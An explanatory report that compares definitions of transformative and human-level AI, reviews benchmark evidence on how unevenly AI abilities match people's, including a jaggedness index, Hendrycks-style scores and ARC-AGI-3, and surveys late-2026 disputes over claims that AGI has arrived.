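# Whether Transformative AI Could Arrive Before Human-Level AI

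## What "transformative" and "human-level" mean

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that causes a change in the world comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that at least matches people across the whole range of human cognitive abilities, from arithmetic and language to planning, learning a new trade and reading another person's mood. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its likeness to people, and a technology can have enormous effects without being like people at all. Even so, writers on the future of AI often treat the two as a single event, or assume that machines must reach the human level before they can change the world on such a scale.

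The order matters because governments, companies and researchers use these milestones to decide when to prepare. A ministry that plans to act once machines match people will act too late if machines that can do half of what people can do are enough to transform the economy. If human-level AI comes first and is adopted slowly over decades, the ministry has more time than it thinks.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

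An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question or a photograph, and produces an output, such as an answer or a label. Most current models learn to do this from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow AI from general-purpose AI. Narrow AI performs one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results, while general-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks.

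A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because which models qualify changes as the technology improves, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no fixed threshold for their size or training compute.

An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. For example, an agent can search for a cheap flight, compare prices and book it, rather than just describe how to find one as a chatbot would. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues distinguish agents from earlier generative models by this ability to act, which directly affects an agent's surroundings and the systems connected to it.

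A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems, often with a human score alongside. Results on benchmarks show that machines do not acquire abilities in the order people do. In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, but still had trouble counting the objects in an image. Researchers call such a profile jagged. A machine with a jagged profile could be far ahead of people in work that matters a great deal and far behind them elsewhere, which is why there is a real question about which milestone comes first.

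### Names that compare machines with people

*Concepts in advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Many of the best-known terms describe the form of a system, usually by comparing it with a person. In one definition on the list, human-level AI matches humans in every or nearly every sphere of intellectual activity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has broad ability, and most definitions require it to match people on most or all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term "superintelligence", defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

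A fourth term, high-level machine intelligence, comes from surveys of experts, and its history shows how much the wording matters. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, coined it to avoid the general notion of a "human level", which they thought was elusive and likely to provoke resistance. They asked respondents about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert wrote back, unable to say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they perhaps should have explained "most" and said whether they meant most professions or the professions in which most people work.

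*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, kept the name but made the standard much stricter. Machines must be able to do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asked respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

If machines could do 95% of all tasks better and more cheaply than people, they would pass the older test, on most readings, but fail the newer one. The economy would probably already look very different. The claim that transformation comes before high-level machine intelligence is therefore modest under the newer, stricter wording, since the last few tasks could delay the milestone for years. It is a bold claim under the older wording, because machines would have to transform the world while still being unable to do most professions.

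The term "AGI" has the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) groups definitions by whether they concern the ability to do most economically valuable work, the range of human professions, the independent pursuit of complex goals in many fields, or the size of the effect on society. It uses "AGI" mainly for human-level general capability. Maas, however, also lists a definition on which AGI is any set of AI systems that powers a transformation as profound as cheap substitutes for all human labour would bring. Under that definition, AGI cannot arrive after the transformation, because AI systems count as AGI only if they power it. Two predictions about AGI may therefore differ only because they use different families of definition, so it helps to check this before concluding that the forecasters disagree.

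### Names that refer to effects

Naming the goal by its form makes sense for someone who wants to build a machine. Maas argues that such names can leave out what matters to people concerned with safety or regulation, which is the effect on society or the appearance of a dangerous capability. Either may come from systems that are not fully general and do not work in a human way. A name tied to form also makes it easy for people to keep raising the standard for "real AGI", so that the term never describes a system already in use.

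Terms that refer to effects, such as "transformative", are hard to apply in advance because nobody can test beforehand whether a machine will cause an industrial revolution. Testers can check for "human-level" performance as soon as a machine is ready by comparing its score on a task with a person's, although such comparisons have problems too.

Many later writers take their definition of transformative AI from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which roughly defines it as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority.

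That is a very high bar. In a later note, Open Philanthropy reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, probably because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution far exceeds the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. It also exceeds the effects of the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. The third brought computers, so an AI that mattered only as much as the computer would not meet the definition.

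### Karnofsky's three conditions

Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a detailed one. AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- The science condition: AI systems could perform, unaided, all the functions of human scientists that are necessary to develop some other technology, and people come to credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the required scale.
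- The work condition: AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide or earned over half of all wages.
- The technology condition: a technology that itself consists mainly of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Two of the definition's three conditions require a large part of the range of human abilities, though the definition seems to leave plenty of room for limited machines.

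"All the functions of human scientists" would include the research activities Karnofsky names elsewhere in the essay: reading the literature, identifying important questions, designing experiments, manipulating objects and writing up results. He notes that each might need a fundamentally different algorithm. A machine that did all of this without help would still not need to be able to comfort a patient or run a school, and it would need scientific skills only in the fields relevant to one technology. Even so, it would have much of what people usually mean by general intelligence.

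The work condition is broader still. The work that earns half of the world's wages includes farming, driving, selling, teaching, bookkeeping and management, and no small set of skills is enough for all of it. A machine could in principle meet the condition and still be unable to do nearly half of all paid work, so the condition falls short of full human-level AI. But it is very close to Müller and Bostrom's high-level machine intelligence, which could do most professions as well as a typical human. Defining "transformative" by the work condition therefore goes a long way towards settling by definition whether transformative AI or human-level AI comes first.

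Only the technology condition clearly does not require a human range of abilities. A surveillance system may need to recognise faces, follow conversations and pick out the few that interest the police, and it may be useless at everything else. The other half of the condition is harder to meet, because surveillance would have to change the world about as much as the steam engine and the factory did together.

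Karnofsky gives examples of limited AI systems that could be transformative. In one, AI analyses scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, speeding up science or technology as much as the Scientific or Industrial Revolution did. In another, AI accelerates a few very important areas of science but remains limited in others. In a third, AI removes most of the labour of interpreting large amounts of data and dramatically boosts surveillance, though he says that whether this would count as transformative depends on how it played out.

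These examples fit the detailed definition poorly. A system that designs experiments but leaves people to carry them out does not perform all the functions of a scientist unaided, so on a strict reading it fails the science condition. It could still meet the rough definition if the acceleration were large enough. Karnofsky allows for this when he writes that neither definition strictly implies the other. The case for transformative AI arriving before human-level AI is therefore strongest under the rough definition, where only the size of the effect matters and people can do whatever the system cannot.

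### Three levels of transformation

The rough definition sets a single threshold. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought this too coarse, because writers were using "transformative" for anything from new banking software to a new stage of civilisation. They proposed three levels and three criteria.

Every level requires practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources of its time. The levels differ in breadth (the number of areas of life the change reaches) and extremity (its magnitude relative to the period).

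Nuclear weapons meet the criterion of irreversibility. They permanently changed how great powers weigh their decisions, because the knowledge of how to build them cannot be erased. But their effects are narrow, mainly concerning war and international relations. Electricity is just as hard to give up. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect that trying to eliminate it now would disrupt health care and trade and cause catastrophic loss of life. Its effects are also broad, reaching almost every part of daily life, but it did not, on its own, change the long-run trends in wealth and well-being as the industrial revolution did. The industrial revolution meets all three criteria. In Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's chart of average world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years, the change in trend is clear even on a logarithmic scale, which compresses large increases.

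The table lists their levels and the kinds of AI they associate with each. The last column shows what each level implies about the order of the two milestones.

| Level | Historical case | AI that might bring it about | Possible before human-level AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of existing surveillance technology; drone swarms | Yes, since one domain is enough |
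| Transformative | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces; automated decision-making that learns from stored data | Very likely, since earlier technologies did it with no cognitive ability |
| Radically transformative | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks, or that automate substantial parts of science | Disputed |

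Karnofsky's rough definition corresponds to the bottom row. This report uses "transformative AI" without a qualifier in that sense, although Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the bare term for their middle level. Some disagreements that seem substantive come partly from this difference in usage. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, defines transformative AI as AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society. It takes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks, but its definition requires change to be broad and irreversible and hardly requires it to be extreme, so something on the scale of electricity might qualify. It is much easier to show that AI could have an impact on that scale without matching people than to show that it could repeat the industrial revolution.

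Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone claim only that AI could plausibly cause transformation at the radical level without fully human-level intelligence, and they call this category more speculative than the others. They acknowledge that some people doubt whether even human-level AI would have so large an effect on its own. Historical support for the claim is limited, because no single invention has clearly produced a change on this scale. Such changes came from clusters of inventions combined with other developments in society. They reply that AI is arguably less a single technology than a method that yields a cluster of them, such as language processing, computer vision and robotics.

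Their scenario of many systems raises another problem of definition. In such a scenario, thousands of specialised services, none of which resembles a person, might together do nearly everything people do for a living. If "human-level" describes a single system, the world has then changed radically before human-level AI exists, but if it describes what machines can do collectively, human-level AI has arrived, or very nearly. People use the term both ways, and one of the definitions of high-level machine intelligence that Maas collected explicitly allows for "a collection of AI systems".

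Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone assume for convenience that breadth and extremity rise together, so their scheme has no level for an AI that works in one narrow domain but has extreme consequences for everyone. A tool that was good only at designing pathogens could be an example.

### When a system could transform the world, and when it has

Human-level AI is defined by ability, so it arrives when a sufficiently able system first exists. Transformation is a process that may take generations. To say which comes first, we have to choose a point in that process to compare with the arrival of human-level AI.

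The definitions differ on whether AI must actually change society or only be capable of it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone stress that their levels refer to the potential for change, because nobody can be certain in advance what a given system will do to society. Karnofsky's work condition also concerns ability alone, so a machine that could do the work would qualify before any employer had bought it. His science condition depends both on what machines can do and on what people later credit to the resulting technology. His rough definition refers to AI that actually sets off a transition.

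Open Philanthropy places the arrival of transformative AI between the point when AI is able to transform the world and the point when it has done so. Its forecast gave at least a 10% chance that, by 2036, developments in AI would have made the eventual effect more or less inevitable, even if the world did not yet look transformed. It compared this to Britain's industrial revolution, whose outcome may have been all but certain by 1810 although most of its impact on the world still lay ahead.

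Whether "transformative" refers to an AI's potential or its results can determine whether transformative AI comes before human-level AI. Suppose a company builds an AI in 2030 that is excellent at research and engineering but poor at much else, full human-level AI appears in 2040, and the first system's discoveries remake the economy by 2060. Transformative AI then arrives ten years before human-level AI if judged by potential, but twenty years after it if judged by results. Historians might even credit the transformation to the human-level systems that joined partway through, and overlook the earlier one.

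Potential is usually more useful than results for planning, because by the time the results are plain it may be too late to shape them. It is also easier to abuse, since almost any promising technology could change the world if enough other conditions are met. A claim about potential therefore needs to state those conditions. For example, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that whether surveillance permanently strengthens authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on technology.

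Convergence Analysis thinks the interval between potential and result may be short, because people have adopted recent technologies faster than earlier ones. It adds that if the systems are highly capable agents, the speed of adoption may be the wrong measure, because the interval would depend on what the agents are able and motivated to do.

### Three possible orders

Transformative AI would come first if abilities narrower than the full human range were enough to bring about the transformation, and if machines acquired them well before the rest. Convergence Analysis describes several ways this might happen. Narrow AI could revolutionise energy production and distribution and end scarcity. A totalitarian state could use AI to defeat its rivals and stay in power indefinitely. A malicious actor could use AI to create a virus that kills nearly everyone. The group also lists mass unemployment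 after AI has automated a large fraction of current tasks, but this is a weaker example because a machine that can do a large fraction of all tasks is already fairly close to human breadth. These scenarios show that it is conceivable for transformative AI to come first, but not how likely it is.

If transformation requires AI to match almost the full range of human abilities, the two milestones arrive at about the same time. Google DeepMind researchers have published a scale of AGI whose second level, "Competent", means performing better than at least half of skilled adults. They think rapid social change may begin once a system reaches that level, and Convergence Analysis treats it as a plausible threshold for transformative AI.

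Some economists define transformative AI in a way that already requires something close to human-level AI. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), transformative AI arrives when AI can broadly substitute for human cognitive work. The model represents this with a parameter, ω, which from then on is above 0 and at most 1. Until that point, human thinking is an essential input, and its scarcity limits output however good machines become at everything else. Afterwards, growth is likely to accelerate, and physical capital becomes the new bottleneck. Economists who use the term this way and say that transformative AI requires something close to human-level AI are partly restating their definition. But the model also includes a substantive claim that growth will not accelerate in this way while people remain essential, and that claim can be true or false whatever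 the milestone is called.

Human-level AI comes before transformative AI if the world is slow to use it. Economists call one version of this delay the productivity J-curve, which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes to Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology may first have to invest heavily in reorganisation, training and other things that the statistics do not capture, and the measured gains appear only later. On this view, a machine could match people at every cognitive task while output kept growing at its old pace for years.

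This last order is possible even if transformation is measured by potential rather than results, because a machine could match people and still be too expensive to use widely. One definition on Maas's list distinguishes AI that can reproduce what a human does, at any cost and speed, from AI that can replace a human because it is as cheap and works in the same situations. A machine that equalled a good engineer but cost a thousand times an engineer's salary to run would be human-level in the first sense. It would not meet Karnofsky's work condition, which requires costs in the range of human wages, and it would have little effect on the economy until the price fell.

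## How closely today's systems match people

The more uneven AI's abilities are, the more room there is for transformative AI to arrive before human-level AI. Testers have to compare machines with people to measure this unevenness, and the phrase "as good as a person" leaves out most of what they need to know.

### What a comparison with people has to specify

Suppose a company announces that its system translates Finnish at human level. Most of the world's adults know no Finnish, so a system that can translate a few tourist phrases beats the typical adult. Matching a professional translator would be much harder. The company also needs to say which texts it means (menus or court judgments), whether the people may use a dictionary, what the system costs to run and how often it may get a sentence badly wrong, because any of these can change whether the claim is true.

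Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out a similar gap in the definitions of AGI that companies use. OpenAI's refers to most economically valuable work and Google's to most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft describes a common view of AGI as AI that matches people at everything. Each definition could be comparing AI with the best person for a given task, a person chosen at random, or an average over all of humanity.

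*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) expresses these choices mathematically. It defines whether a system A is an AGI only relative to four parameters, written AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). T is the set of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the measure of performance, and B is the budget of computation, memory, practice, time and tools. A tester can summarise performance as, for example, the average score across tasks, weighted by μ, or the highest score that the system reaches on all but a small share δ of the tasks.

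These two summaries can rank the same candidates in opposite orders. For example, a system that scores 100 on nine tasks out of ten and 0 on the tenth has a higher average than a person who scores 80 on every task, by 90 to 80. But the score reached on at least 95% of tasks is 0 for the system and 80 for the person. An employer might prefer the system if they check every piece of work, but would be wise to choose the person if they can't.

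Majumdar concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition, since people vary widely and have no fixed set of tasks or tools. This is a good objection to unqualified claims, but a tester can answer it by specifying the people, tasks and tools in advance. Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. If the test uses an average score, this can happen only to a system near the pass mark, because replacing 1% of the tasks moves an average of scores between 0 and 1 by at most 0.01.

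People can do more with better technology, so the human side of the comparison changes as tools improve. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. To avoid this, they tie their definition of AGI to what individuals can do today.

AI can become cheaper without becoming more capable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends continue, better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a machine that costs a thousand times an engineer's salary would cost about the same as the engineer after five years. They add that newer systems may need much more computing power, which would slow the fall in the cost of the most useful work.

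### Three choices of human baseline

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a single well-educated adult rather than with the pooled knowledge of every expert. The standard is higher than "well-educated" suggests, because full marks represent someone who has mastered every area of the test. Many university graduates would presumably lose points on calculus or musical judgement.

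*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 scale from Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by level and separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the scale put frontier language models on the first level, "Emerging", and treated the second, "Competent", as closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Fletcher and Khan note that the scale leaves open which tasks should count.

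Genewein and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, adopt the "Competent" level as their definition of AGI, but they describe it as the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The original scale requires a Competent system to outperform at least half of skilled adults. That standard is much higher for skills that few people have, such as translating Finnish, which the median human can't do at all but the median skilled adult does fluently.

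"Most tasks" is also a much easier standard to meet than "the whole range". A system that forgot everything overnight could still reach the median on most cognitive tasks if most of them took less than a day. It couldn't get full marks on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which scores long-term memory separately. Their baseline is therefore the closest of the three to human-level AI in the full sense, although it leaves out physical skills such as movement and touch.

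### Scores against a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues base their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results, based on which scores tend to rise and fall together. The test divides cognition into ten domains worth ten points each and uses tasks adapted from tests that psychologists give people. The table shows the scores of two OpenAI models.

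| Domain | Example of what it tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unfamiliar rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
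| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Mentally rotating a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all in these tests. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories or avoiding invented facts. The test for invented facts includes a question about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

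The total gives every domain the same weight, though Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn against relying on the total, because a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Their method specifies tasks for people to grade and has no fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for companies to train a model to the test, but two graders may disagree.

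Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure human-level AI and do not try to predict automation, so a total of 57% does not mean that a system is 57% of the way to transforming the economy. They also list kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems able to create pandemic pathogens or attack power grids.

These scores are now old. In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released the stronger GPT-6 Astra. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott predicted that ordinary engineering would close most of the remaining gaps but that long-term memory would need a breakthrough. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028. In a later note on the article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

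### Strengths that hide weaknesses

A model can get around a missing ability by relying on one it has. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and give two main examples, both involving memory.

In the first case, a model with no lasting memory relies on its context window, the text it can take in at once. A programmer working on a large project might paste in all the code at the start of each session. The model can then answer questions about the project, but it retains nothing after the session ends. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

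A model that misremembers facts can look them up with a search tool. This prevents many errors, but the model still cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and searching a database does not replace learning from experience. Someone who sees only the corrected answers may wrongly conclude that the memory problem has gone away.

People use notebooks and search engines too, so whether these workarounds should count against a machine depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone asking whether AI has the same abilities as a person should examine what it can do without them. An employer cares whether the job gets done, and for a two-hour job a long context window may work as well as a memory. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 case in which AI helped translate a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Software may suit this approach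 unusually well, because the files record what has been done. A new manager learning over several months which colleagues to trust has no such record.

A test can also underestimate a system when a weakness in one skill hides a strength in another. Khoja and Hiscott describe models that did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that involves completing visual patterns. When testers described the same puzzles in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The models could do much of the reasoning but could not interpret the images properly.

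### Moravec's paradox and jaggedness

The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that machines could do some tasks better than any person and still struggle with ones that seem basic. Perception took far more computation than high-level reasoning. The usual explanation for this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, is that sight and movement feel easy to people because evolution has refined them for hundreds of millions of years, while algebra feels hard because humans began doing it only recently.

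*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) connects this history to the current term "jaggedness", which it credits to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who in 2023 studied how uneven AI performance affected consultants' productivity. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that how hard a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI could do it. This makes AI awkward to use at work, because someone who watches a model write an excellent market analysis may reasonably, but wrongly, trust it with a simpler calculation.

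People's abilities are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues compare a model with a group of people. They call the model smooth if its relative strengths and weaknesses match the group's, however good or bad it is overall, and jagged if they differ.

### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose a way to express jaggedness as a single number. They first work out how far a model's score x on each task is from the human average m, measured in human standard deviations s (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). They then cap the result so that one extreme score cannot dominate:

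z = max(−C, min(C, (x − m) / s))

With C set to 3, a model ten standard deviations above people counts as three above. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these capped scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z − z̄)² ]

An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task. The highest possible value is C.

Their worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong school students. The human average was 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. People averaged 64.2% on it, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

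| Model | AIME 2025 | Capped z | ARC-AGI-1 | Capped z | Average z | Index J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in roughly the top 3% of people who took the mathematics test and the bottom 16% on the puzzles. The newer model improved on both, but much more on the puzzles, so the index fell by about 0.6.

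Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and it cannot show that AI in general is becoming less jagged. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between a model's results on them, and a third task could reverse the trend. For example, if both models were two standard deviations below people on another task, the index would rise slightly between the models, from 1.70 to 1.76.

The tests also have maximum scores, and a model that reached both would get z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47. Any model that keeps improving on these two tests must eventually reach that index, even if its other abilities are moving further apart.

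The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. Morris and colleagues use experts for mathematics but people in general for the puzzles. Ordinary adults would do far worse than competition entrants on AIME. If comparing the models with ordinary adults raised both to the cap of 3 in mathematics, their indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3.

Capping scores hides changes at the top. Suppose a model improves from five to twenty standard deviations above people on one task, and from one standard deviation below people to level with them on another. The real gap between the two tasks has grown from 6 to 20, but the cap reduces both high scores to 3, so the index falls from 2 to 1.5 and the model appears smoother. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the cap is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the top 1% or 0.1%. That would make the cap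 easier to interpret but would still discard information about abilities far beyond the human range, which may matter most for whether limited AI can transform the world.

### Results in late 2026

The most striking recent change is on ARC-AGI-3, an ARC Prize Foundation benchmark that resembles a set of unfamiliar video games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers left out the cultural knowledge that models usually rely on. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that leading models scored below 1% and people scored 100% when the benchmark launched in March 2026.

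About six months later, ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A harness is the software that passes each new situation in a test to the model and sends back the model's moves. The standard harness treats every company's models alike. The adapter also preserves Astra's reasoning between requests, so it can continue a line of thought.

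The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with rival models because all of them work under the same conditions. The adapter is arguably better for comparing Astra with people, since human players can remember their reasoning between moves. Astra is well below people with the standard harness and level with them with the adapter, which shows how much a model's results can depend on help with memory.

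Humanity's Last Exam is harder to interpret as a comparison with people. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote graduate-level questions in subjects from physics to the humanities, and the organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 model scored 8% and GPT-4o scored 2.7%, when models were passing 90% on popular tests. The selection guaranteed low scores at the start. Those scores do not show that the models were worse than people, because no individual has graduate-level knowledge of every subject and most adults would get very little right.

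In mathematics, AI should now be compared with the best specialists. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve for over 150 years. Zvi reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, and a joint proof does not show what Claude could have done alone.

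In the same issue, Zvi calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for writing. Both judgements could be right, because their test measures skills such as writing a clear, well-organised paragraph, while a critic compares AI writing with the work of good authors.

Driving and physical work also remain difficult for AI. In November 2026 the computer scientist Yann LeCun said that no car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he also said that robots cannot match an untrained eight-year-old.

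Other well-known failures come from older models. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott reported that the best systems did only slightly better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on a test of spatial reasoning, compared with 88.9% for people, and invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts. These areas are worth checking, but the history of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the older results may be a poor guide to the newest models.

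### Whether the profile is becoming more even

ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence that AI systems' abilities are becoming more like people's, because systems went from failing the test almost completely to scoring respectably within months. But systems have also improved at what they already did well. If a model learns to play unfamiliar games at the human level while its mathematics advances from competition problems to open research questions, it has lost a weakness, but its overall mix of abilities is no more like a person's.

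Whether GPT-5's abilities are more uneven than GPT-4's depends on the measure. In the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, the standard deviation across the ten domains rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, which suggests a more uneven profile. But the average score more than doubled, from 2.7 to 5.7, so the standard deviation fell from about the size of the average to just over half of it. Neither measure captures abilities beyond the human level, because no domain can score more than ten.

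The way researchers choose tests also distorts the picture. Benchmark designers look for tasks models cannot do, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did, and stop using tests once they become too easy. New benchmarks therefore keep revealing weaknesses even while the total number of weaknesses shrinks. A fair measurement would follow a fixed and varied set of tasks over several generations of models. Morris and colleagues suggest that the set could cover ten to twenty broad cognitive abilities, or practical skills from an official list of occupations. One such list has 232 work activities and another has about 14,000 skills. In January 2026 they wrote that nobody yet measured jaggedness, and their own two-task example does not provide that measurement.

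Which milestone comes first depends more on the weaknesses that are slowest to improve than on the average. A system that cannot learn on the job could fall short of human-level AI for years, even while it improves at almost everything else and its jaggedness index falls.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Some people argued that AGI existed well before GPT-6 Astra. Fletcher and Khan note that Elon Musk claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. They also cite Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who suggested that some commercial models had reached a kind of AGI and compared Claude's coding with that of the company's top engineers.

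After Astra's release in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, spoke of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. In November, replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, Musk claimed that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista notes that he did not name the model he meant or offer specific evidence.

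In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Australian specialists disputed OpenAI's claim that the AGI era has arrived. Genewein and colleagues write that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. LeCun made his remarks about driving and robots in reply to Musk.

LeCun's examples combine two objections. The comparison with a child's physical skills does not apply to Hendrycks and colleagues, who deliberately exclude movement and touch. The 20 hours of driving practice are a better argument, because they concern how quickly someone can learn a new skill. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. On his definition, a system that needs vast amounts of data to drive well is less intelligent than a teenager, even if it ends up the safer driver.

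Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and found that the answer depends on which family of definitions is used. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance. It did not support the claim under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests or efficient learning, and economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so other assessors might reach different results.

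Some of those verdicts may have changed since. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the objection that models cannot cope with unfamiliar problems, at least when the software preserves their reasoning. The objection about long-term memory needs a new test, since Hendrycks and colleagues have not published a score for any model after GPT-5. Neither Astra's results nor a better memory score would show that AI can do everything people can.

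Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observes that the meaning of AGI has shifted since its use in technical papers. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and an agreement that limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The companies agreed that independent experts would check any declaration of AGI. Such terms can give a company a large financial stake in whether a system is called AGI, even if the system itself hasn't changed.

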